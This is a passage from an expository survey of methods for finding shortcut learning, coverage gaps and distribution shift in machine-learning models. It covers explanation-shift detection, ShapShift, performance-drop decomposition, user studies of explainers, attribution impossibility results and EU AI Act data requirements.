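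A few examples may not be enough either. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) ignores any combination of tags with fewer than ten images, because error rates for such small groups are unreliable. If cows on sand made up 0.5% of 1,000 labelled photographs, there would be only five such images, and *HiBug2* would ignore that combination.

Like a person, a language model can suggest "cow on sand" without having any such photograph. Zhang and colleagues' system may propose "bicycle at night" for a collection taken entirely by day, but it could not confirm that the detector fails at night. They acknowledge that the coverage of the evaluation data limits what slice discovery can find. HiBug2 goes further and predicts which slices outside the validation set will cause errors. In its experiments, classifier performance fell by up to 64.6% on the predicted slices. That figure is the largest drop, so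 it does not show how often such predictions are right, and checking each one requires new labelled examples.

### Turning a suspicion into a test

Once someone suspects a shortcut, they can build a test set in which the shortcut and the label disagree. For the cows and camels, the developer photographs 50 examples of each combination of animal and background and measures accuracy separately for each. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

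| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 98% | 40% |
| Camel | 60% | 96% |

Average accuracy is 97% on the original test set, which contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, but 50% on the swapped photographs. With only 100 swapped photographs, the margin of error on the 50% is about 10 percentage points either way.

Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar scenery rather than the misleading background. The developer can check by photographing both animals on a background typical of neither, such as tarmac. If accuracy there is 90%, unfamiliarity accounts for perhaps 7 of the 47 points, and the misleading background probably accounts for most of the rest.

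The drop also depends on how many swapped photographs the developer chose to include, so it doesn't predict the loss of accuracy in deployment. If 20% of deployment photographs are swapped and the two animals are equally common, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50%, or 87.6%.

When new photographs are hard to get, a developer can edit existing ones, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. Editing changes only the suspected feature, but it can leave traces that also affect the model. Swapping random patches, as in the X-ray study, is a good check for this because it leaves similar traces without moving a marker.

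Sometimes the examples already exist in a large collection but nobody has tagged them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied how to find which of a classifier's errors on toxic comments belong to a slice. For several slices, asking a person to label the most uncertain cases gave competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the available slice labels.

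The developer should keep some of the new examples out of training, preferably those from places that supplied no training photographs. Otherwise the retrained model may learn the particular beaches in the new pictures, and the new test set would not reveal this because it would contain the same beaches.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to identify gaps or shortcomings in their training, validation and testing data that prevent compliance with the Act, and to work out how to address them. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and migration. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting intended for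 the system, as far as its purpose requires.

Article 10 sets its data requirements according to the system's intended use, so a high score on a random split would be weak evidence of compliance. A provider of an X-ray model would have to consider whether the test images resemble those from the hospitals that will use the model. Article 10 does not require explainers or any particular kind of test.

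These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

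The amendment also adds Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive personal data to address bias, but only if the processing is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. A hospital supplier that has never recorded patients' ethnic origin could use it to check whether its model makes more errors for some ethnic groups than for others.

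## How can explanations show that deployment data differ from training data?

A test set built around one suspected shortcut is little help in detecting other changes. Once a model is in use, its inputs can change in ways nobody suspected, and the correct answers, or labels, often arrive late or never. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring before anyone acts on the predictions, when there are no labels, from monitoring afterwards, when developers can often collect some.

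Without labels, a developer can compare the model's feature attributions on new inputs with those on old ones. Attributions cover only the features the model uses, whereas comparing the inputs themselves will also pick up differences in features the model ignores. Attributions also keep each feature's contribution separate, so they can reveal changes that cancel out in the predictions.

### The Explanation Shift Detector

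Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, look for explanation shift, a difference between the distribution of explanations on known data and on new data. Their detector takes five steps:

1. Train the model f on the training data.
2. Compute attributions, usually SHAP values, for held-out examples from the same source. Using the training examples themselves would mix in the effects of overfitting.
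3. Compute attributions for the new, unlabelled examples.
4. Mark the held-out attributions 0 and the new ones 1, and train a second classifier, g, to tell them apart.
5. Measure g's AUC on attributions it was not trained on. An AUC of 0.5 means that g can't tell old from new, and 1 means that it always can.

If g is a logistic regression, its coefficients also indicate which features' attributions have changed.

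### An irrelevant feature and a swap

Suppose the model is f(x) = x₁ and both features average 0 in the training data. The attributions are (x₁, 0). If the average of x₂ rises to 5 in deployment, the attributions don't change and the AUC stays at 0.5, although comparing the inputs would reveal the shift. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this with boosted trees and 50,000 rows. Adding 1 to a feature unrelated to the label changed the inputs but not the predictions or the explanations.

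This saves the developer from irrelevant alarms, but a model may also ignore a feature because it never varied in training, as with the "day" tag earlier. When night photographs appear in deployment, counting the tags would reveal the change, but the "day" tag's attribution may stay at zero.

In another example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, and the two features swap ranges:

| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
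| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3, most often near 2 | 1 to 3, most often near 2 |
| Attribution of x₁ (x₁ − 0.5) | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution of x₂ (x₂ − 1.5) | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

Each feature is spread evenly over its range. The paper says the predictions are also spread evenly between 1 and 3, but the sum of two such independent features has a triangular distribution that peaks at 2. The argument still holds because the distribution is the same before and after the swap. Comparing predictions would therefore show no difference, while g could reach an AUC of 1.

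Comparing the inputs would reveal the swap just as easily. The swap may also be harmless, because the model remains correct if the label is still the sum of the two features. The predictions keep their distribution only because the model is linear. Boosted trees trained on the original ranges can't extrapolate, so they would predict about 2 for every new row.

The example also depends on keeping the background data fixed. If the developer subtracted the new averages, 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, both attributions would again run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the shift would disappear. An example in the paper's appendix subtracts each dataset's own average, which makes the two distributions of attributions identical, although the paper calls them different.

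### When only the correlation changes

Sometimes the features become correlated while each keeps its own distribution, and tests that check one feature at a time can't detect this change. Mougan and colleagues use a linear model, f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂, to argue that Shapley values can detect it, but whether they do depends on how the explainer fills in missing features.

Suppose both features average 0 with a variance of 1, and their correlation rises from 0 to ρ. The marginal attribution of x₁ is ax₁ both before and after. It is a rescaled input, so testing it gives the same result as testing x₁. The conditional attribution, with the correlation estimated from the new data, is

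φ₁ = ax₁ + ½ρ(bx₁ − ax₂).

If a = b = 1 and ρ = 0.2, this is 1.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which has a variance of about 1.18 instead of 1. With enough rows, a test could detect the difference. But the explainer must first estimate the new correlation, which the developer could compare directly with the old one. If the explainer keeps the training correlation of 0, the conditional attribution is also ax₁, and the advantage disappears.

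If a model multiplies its two features, f(x) = x₁x₂, even marginal attributions change when the correlation between the features changes. Each feature gets half the product, so when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, the average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. In an experiment of this kind, tests of the separate inputs found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests of the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. However, the average prediction also rises, from 0 to 0.2.

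Mougan and colleagues compared several monitoring methods in two experiments. In one, they gradually increased the correlation between two features. In the other, they trained a model on US census records of White people and gradually added people from another ethnic group to the new data. The table shows how closely each method's signal followed the size of the change, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The census results are for boosted trees.

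| What the method compares | Rising correlation | Rising share of a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, one column at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |

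Attributions did well in both experiments, but so did predictions, and the simplest input test did slightly better with the new group. The input classifier may have scored low because it was a logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation when the averages stay the same. The table shows only how steadily each signal rises, not how often it raises a false alarm.

### What the detector adds

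The detector's main advantage over comparing predictions is that it indicates which features are involved. Mougan and colleagues trained models on Californian census records from 2014 and applied them to records from 2018. For the model predicting income, attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico. The most important feature in Puerto Rico's change was place of birth for the income model and citizenship for the employment model. For the model predicting long commutes, attributions changed more in Kansas than in Puerto Rico. The results therefore depend on the model's task as well as on the population.

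Explanation shifts also depend on how much the model has learned. In another census experiment, decision trees with only one or two levels of splits showed no explanation shift when a new group appeared, but more complex models showed one. A very simple model may be safe from some shifts, or it may be ignoring features that now matter.

The researchers also compared marginal with conditional values for linear models in California and Puerto Rico. Across four tasks, the AUCs were between 0.69 and 0.79, and switching between the two versions changed them by about one part in a million. This is little evidence about other models, because both kinds of attribution for a linear model are usually linear combinations of the inputs, so a linear detector receives much the same information either way.

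### Harmful shifts that leave attributions unchanged

The detector uses only the model, the old inputs and the new inputs, so it can't detect a pure concept shift, such as the earlier relabelling of cats as dogs. Any other method that uses only these three has the same limit. Mougan and colleagues also cite proofs that nobody can reliably predict performance on unlabelled data without assumptions about the kind of shift.

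This limitation is serious in practice, as *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples. An alarm may still go off if the inputs change at the same time, but it will not show that the labels have changed.

The detector can even miss a shift in the inputs if the model relies on a shortcut. For example, the four cow and camel models from earlier all fit training data that had only cows on grass and camels on sand. In deployment, the two animals are equally common, and 20% of the photographs of each animal have the other's usual background. The AUC below is for marginal attributions that use the training data as background data, and for a detector flexible enough to recognise any new combination of attributions.

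| Model | Accuracy in use | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 100% | 0.5 |
| Background only | 80% | 0.5 |
| Cow's shape and grass | 90% | 0.6 |
| Cow's shape or grass | 90% | 0.6 |

The model that uses only the background loses the most accuracy, but the detector finds no change. Half the photographs still show grass and half sand, so the attributions have the same distribution as before. The swapped photographs produce new attributions only in the two models that combine both features. Tagging a sample would reveal the swapped photographs regardless of the model used.

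### Does an alarm come before the harm?

Explanations can stay the same while performance falls, especially if the developer checks only the most important features. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to the inputs of a random forest trained on synthetic data. Its AUC fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but TreeSHAP ranked the same five features highest, in the same order. In a US dataset on reoffending, they changed age and race. The false positive rate in the protected group rose from 37.8% to 70.4%, but age was not among the top five features before or after the change.

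But a ranking can stay the same when the underlying values change. In one of Mougan and colleagues' tests, adding 1 to both inputs changed the distribution of SHAP values but not their order. Comparing full distributions might therefore have detected some of the changes that Zafar and colleagues' rankings missed.

The reverse also happened with another kind of noise in a survey of consumer spending, where two of a random forest's three most important features swapped places while its AUC fell only from 87% to 86.55%. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several signals, and their system raised an alert in every experiment, including one in which the AUC fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%. Every experiment used altered data, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

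*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests when attributions give an early warning, using models that classify networks, such as groups of linked financial transactions. Suppose a model can recognise fraud from either of two patterns, and one gradually disappears. Predictions stay correct while the other pattern survives, but the attributions change as soon as the model relies more on the surviving pattern. The paper measures harm against a guarantee that the model's set of possible answers contains the right one 90% of the time.

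In simulations of four kinds of gradual change, the median warning came 8 to 14.5 time steps before the guarantee failed, depending on the kind. These results use two signals, and the researchers added the second after the first came too late in one of the four cases. The warning also required the model to have a second pattern to rely on, and there was no early warning when both patterns vanished at once.

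The main signal tracks how much importance the model's original patterns have lost. When the simulated networks gained more background links, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs, but this signal raised no alarm in any of them. The second signal, which tracks how importance is distributed, raised an alarm in 29 of those runs but also gave a false alarm in one of ten harmless runs held back for testing.

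On real Bitcoin transactions, the main signal came 27 steps before the harm when the change was artificial and gradual. When a darknet market actually shut down, none of the label-free signals gave a warning in any of 15 repetitions. Attributions may therefore help with gradual changes, but we don't yet know how well they work on those that occur naturally.

### Which groups moved the average prediction?

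Once a developer knows that predictions have changed, they need to find out which inputs are responsible. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in the average prediction among changes in the proportions of subgroups.

Suppose a hospital's model for predicting return visits is a tree with three leaves. The shares and predicted risks below are invented, and the shares are those used earlier for the hospital's surrogate tree.

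| Leaf | Share in training | Share in use | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 62% | 52% | 10% |
| 65 or over, at most five medicines | 37.8% | 33% | 20% |
| 65 or over, more than five medicines | 0.2% | 15% | 50% |

The average prediction rises from 13.86% to 19.30%. Two proportions have changed: the share of patients aged 65 or over (38% to 48%), and the share of those patients who take more than five medicines (0.5% to 31%). ShapShift treats these two proportions as the players in a Shapley calculation:

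1. Changing only the age share raises the average prediction by 1.02 percentage points. If the medicine share has already changed, it adds 1.94 points. The average is 1.48.
2. Changing only the medicine share adds 3.50 points. If the age share has already changed, it adds 4.42 points. The average is 3.96.

The two contributions add up to the full rise of 5.44 points, most of which comes from the larger share of older patients who take many medicines.

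Bewley and colleagues use proportions within groups because each can change separately. If they changed the share of one leaf directly, they would have to adjust the other leaves' shares to keep the total at 100%, and there are many ways to do that.

For a single tree, this explanation is always complete. Other models need an extra term for changes that the chosen tree doesn't capture:

| Model | Tree that ShapShift analyses | Part left unexplained | Does the model use the tree's splits? |
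|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | The model itself | None | Yes |
| Many trees | The member tree that leaves the least unexplained | Varies | Yes, together with the other trees' splits |
| Any other model | A surrogate tree | Varies | Not necessarily |

The unexplained part arises when the full model's average prediction within a leaf differs between the old and new data. The surrogate is therefore built to keep these differences small, whereas an ordinary surrogate groups inputs with similar predictions. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, this reduced the unexplained part from 73% to 8.1%. The surrogate may still split on a feature the network doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

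The version for many trees was tested on a random forest of 100 trees that classifies breast masses as benign or malignant. The average prediction was 0.253 lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for cases reported that month. The worst tree left 31.2% of this drop unexplained and the best left 0.4%. According to the best tree, the drop came almost entirely from more cases having a value of 2 or less for "normal nucleoli", a measurement of structures inside the cell nucleus.

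Although only a small part of the change is unexplained, another tree might explain almost as much with different features. The unexplained part can also be small because opposite changes in different leaves cancel out. The analysis does not show why the measurements changed, but Bewley and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a biological difference or a change in testing.

A larger evaluation covered 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. Trees with eight leaves left less than 6% unexplained on average for every type of model. However, both here and in the breast-cancer case, each model was trained on data from both sides of the shift. The tests therefore show how well ShapShift explains a change in predictions, but not how it performs when a model is applied to data unlike its training data.

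A complete coverage gap could also prevent ShapShift from analysing that tree. If the training data contained no patients aged 65 or over, the share of them taking more than five medicines would be undefined. ShapShift builds its surrogate trees so that this never happens. It also has nothing to explain if the average prediction stays the same, as it did when the two features swapped ranges.

### Dividing a drop in performance

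A developer who has some labels from deployment can measure the drop in performance and ask what kind of shift caused it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop into three parts. This requires enough labels to evaluate the model, but fewer than training a new one would.

P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average errors on inputs of kind x under P and Q. These errors can be compared only for inputs that occur in both distributions, so the method also uses a shared distribution S, which weights each kind of input in proportion to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of x under P and Q. Inputs that are common in both distributions get the most weight.

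In an invented example, patients over 65 make up 20% of the training data and 60% of the deployment data. The model's error for younger patients is 10% in both. For older patients it is 20% in training and 30% in use. The formula gives older patients a share of 36% in S. The average error rises from 12% to 22%, and the ten extra points divide as follows:

| Source of the increase | Calculation | Points | Suggested remedy |
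|---|---|---|---|
| More of the familiar inputs that the model already found hard | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] = 13.6 − 12 | 1.6 | Reweight the existing training data |
| A changed relation between inputs and labels | E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] = 17.2 − 13.6 | 3.6 | Label new data or add features |
| Inputs that were rare or absent in training | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] = 22 − 17.2 | 4.8 | Collect and label more of these inputs |

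The parts don't separate the two kinds of shift perfectly. If the error for older patients had stayed at 20%, the last part would have been 2.4 points instead of 4.8, so half of it comes from the changed relation. Cai and colleagues also say the division between the two parts attributed to changed inputs can be somewhat arbitrary. The hospital could try reweighting before it collects more data, because one in five training patients is already over 65.

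To estimate S from real data, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, then give more weight to examples that are hard to classify as either. Unlike g in the Explanation Shift Detector, this classifier uses the inputs themselves.

They tested the method by predicting employment from census data, using shifts they had created and therefore understood:

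| Training data | Main source of the drop | Remedy | Accuracy on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education, for use in Maryland | Changed relation | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | Unfamiliar inputs | Train on more people of all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Changed mix of inputs | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

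In the first case, people in Maryland tended to be better educated, and education affects employment, so two people with the same recorded features could have different chances of a job in the two states. The calculation indicated that the relation between the recorded features and employment had changed, but a person had to suggest education as the missing feature. In the second case, an explanation did help. The researchers computed feature importance for the classifier that separated training from deployment inputs, and age ranked highest, which suggested what kind of people to add.

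Correcting the wrong kind of shift may not help. Cai and colleagues examined a network for satellite images that was trained to produce internal features that look the same for old and new images. This training reduced the loss from changed features, but the relation between those features and the labels then differed more between the old and new images. The network did no better on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

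The average can also hide a large drop in performance for a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that similarly separates changed inputs from changed outcomes, then checks whether either has caused a large drop for some subgroup. An expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop in advance.

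## Do explanations help people find gaps they did not already suspect?

Many of the successes described so far began with a hint, such as a visible tag, a drop in performance or a curve that an expert found odd. A developer can use explanations to confirm a suspected fault, find an unsuspected one, or rule faults out, and each use needs different evidence.

A developer who suspects that a model relies on the wrong feature can test this by altering the feature and checking whether the predictions change, as in the test with the tag on horse photographs. An explainer suits this task if it highlights the feature in models that rely on it and not in others.

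Testing whether an explainer helps people find unknown faults is harder. Researchers have to hide the fault from participants and compare their results with those of people who see no explanations. They also should not show participants only examples that contain the fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises studies that do this, because in practice someone first has to find those examples.

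How strongly a clean review of explanations counts against a fault depends on how often such reviews detect the faults that exist. Suppose that 30% of models have a serious shortcut, and that a review detects 40% of these shortcuts and raises a false alarm for 10% of models without one. If the review finds nothing, the chance that the model has a shortcut falls from 30% to only about 22%. With a detection rate of 95% and the same false-alarm rate, it would fall to about 2%.

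### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and compared 15 attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heat maps from one of three gradient-based methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

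| Planted fault | Heat maps | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds, such as all birds on sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Highlighted the background | Median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, with wide disagreement |
| Wrong labels on some training images | Looked much the same whether an image's label was right or wrong | Median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, mostly because of wrong predictions |
| Some trained weights reset to random values | Hardly changed for several methods | Rejected the model because of wrong predictions |
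| Images of a kind absent from training | Often looked like maps from a model trained on such images | Rejected the model because of wrong predictions |

A sound model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3. The heat maps clearly showed only one fault, the misleading background, yet testers rejected the model with this fault least firmly. Most of them said that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model.

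The result for wrong labels makes sense, because a heat map shows where the evidence is, and a dog's face is still the relevant part of a picture mislabelled "bird". The last result is a bigger problem for finding coverage gaps, because it means a normal-looking heat map does not show that the model has seen similar images before.

The testers could recognise wrong predictions because they knew something about dogs. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might use explanations differently in a task where they have no such knowledge.

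### When nobody names the fault

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find spurious signals they did not already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the signal to other images and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model biased if more than 85% of predictions switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

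They compared heat maps using a visual similarity score, on which 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the stage of bone development.

| Heat maps compared | Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
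| Sound model on a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Biased and sound models on an X-ray without a tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes through the network.)

The first two rows show that the maps highlighted the tag in biased models, but also partly in sound ones. Someone who already suspects the tag would learn more than the maps show by adding it to some images and counting how many predictions change. This test separated the models so clearly that the researchers used it to define which ones were biased.

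The third row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. The researchers conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem to this developer. The scores support this well for guided backpropagation, whose maps looked alike for both models. The other three methods produced different maps for the two models, but a difference between separately trained networks doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

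The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone who suspected it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21. Concept vectors detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but they did not detect the blur. Scores for other concepts did not indicate a problem. Influence functions responded to all three signals. When the researchers explained a prediction for an image with one of these signals, more of the top-ranked training images also had it, but the researchers had to know which image to choose.

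A method called ACE proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. In the researchers' tests, segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned only some of them about possible misleading signals. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The table gives median ratings.

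| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the biased model. Explanations may have had some effect without a warning, since the median rating of the biased model fell from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influential images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. A lower rating also doesn't mean anyone identified the signal, which a developer would need to know before collecting better data.

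The husky and wolf experiment was more encouraging partly because nearly half of its participants had suspected the snow before they saw any explanation.

### Do groups of errors lead to correct hypotheses?

Slice discovery gives people a group of errors to describe instead of a heat map. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested it on faults the researchers had not planted. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, such as trains and broccoli. Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. The groups came from Domino, from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors.

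The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
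| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. This study offers better evidence about finding unknown faults than the heat-map studies do, because nobody told the students what to look for and the researchers checked each answer on new photographs.

Even so, about a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino were wrong, and the students had no easy way to tell which. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all hypotheses from the two tools. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of groups.

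The groups these tools show can mislead because the tools select for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all trains and also 30% of trains in snow. A tool might show 20 snowy trains, 15 of which the model missed. A user could wrongly conclude from this group that the model does worse in snow. A fresh sample of snowy trains, including those the model detected, would reveal the mistake. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should show users such counter-evidence.

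### A limit on what attributions can prove

There is also a mathematical reason for caution about SHAP and integrated gradients. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can work out how a model's output changes when one feature changes slightly. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

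- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the background data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that features can vary continuously around the input, that some background data lie outside the small range under study, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine the same behavior inside that range with many different behaviors outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually meet this last condition.

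Suppose a person must decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output stays constant near the input or that it rises. For any rule based only on the attributions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where the two terms are the rule's chances of being right when the first or the second hypothesis is true, each measured on the model that is hardest for the rule. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

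Suppose a model has one feature and outputs 0.5 when the input is 0.5, and the background data are 0 and 1 in equal shares. Completeness then requires the attribution at 0.5 to equal 0.5 minus the average of the outputs at 0 and 1. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the output can either stay at 0.5 or rise with the feature, and in both cases straight lines can connect this section to any outputs at 0 and 1. The attribution can therefore be the same whether or not the output changes near the input.

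| Outputs at 0 and 1 | Attribution if the output is constant near 0.5 | Attribution if it rises near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attribution depends only on the outputs at the ends, not on those in between. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, and a positive one doesn't prove that raising the feature raises the output.

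Some attributions can still be useful despite the theorem. It concerns guarantees that hold for all models of a flexible type, and it considers only small changes around one input. Replacing grass with sand is a large change. The four cow and camel models also fall outside the theorem's assumptions because their features are yes-or-no. Shapley values distinguished every pair of these models except one.

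To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could show if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, whereas someone looking for a hospital tag would examine a whole region.

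Developers can still answer such questions in two ways. For a small enough change, they can rely on the gradient, which measures the effect of such changes. For larger changes, they can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. With about 20,000 runs, a developer would detect more than 90% of models whose output changes by over 1% when the pixels change by up to 5%, and would raise no false alarms. By the same reasoning, testing one feature would take only about five runs.

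*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. If one version of the cow model relies on shape and an equally accurate version relies on grass, a faithful ranking has to change between them. This is another reason to explain several refitted models.

### When explanations do help

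Defenders of explainers can point out that they work under some conditions, such as when the fault is visible in the features the explanation uses. The tag and the stripes met this condition, but the blur mostly did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explainers may be effective even for unknown signals, and proposes a way to compare types of explainer on this task.

Knowledge of the subject also matters. The finding that asthma lowered the risk of death from pneumonia looked wrong only to people who knew that asthma is dangerous. But such knowledge can mislead people about what a model does. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes user studies, including one with a biased husky-versus-wolf classifier, in which participants tried to predict a model's decisions. Participants who relied only on what they knew about the animals would have predicted the biased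 model's decisions badly. The studies also found that people could predict worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

Explanations help most dependably when people test the suspicions they raise, for example by swapping the markers on the chest X-rays. Explanations that are often wrong can still be useful if each test takes little effort.

### Language models that propose the fault

Some recent systems use language models to propose faults, and several also test the proposed faults. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) describes one that works from explanations. An explainer finds the moments in a recording that most affect the classifier's output, and the program silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model looks for sounds that recur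 within a class. The program keeps a sound if at least three of the six sets of descriptions support it.

The researchers built five biased datasets, including one in which every clip of applause also contained laughter. Four of the five classifiers relied on the extra sound, meaning that they did significantly worse on clips without it. The program correctly identified the sound for three of them (laughter, male speech and speaking). For the fourth, it output "continuous sound" instead of wind. The fifth classifier had not learned to use the sound of a clock, and the program's output did not include one.

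This improves on the earlier studies because nobody told the language models which sounds the researchers had planted. But the explanations may account for only part of the result. The applause clips in the clean dataset contained no laughter, so describing whole clips might have revealed the same difference. The main evidence against this is a single case, the clock. The program also reported an "explosion" for the clean applause model, which the researchers attribute to a misidentified burst of clapping. They did not count this as a false alarm because they checked only for the planted sounds.

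*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from the training data instead of explanations. A language model reads unlabelled texts and proposes patterns as short computer rules, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word". UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Language models then rewrite texts to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer, and UNMASK checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

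This produced ten patterns on a standard collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them for the classifier BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data, yet neither classifier relied on it. Researchers had already documented biases in this collection, and the language model may have been trained on text describing them, so the confirmed faults were not entirely unknown.

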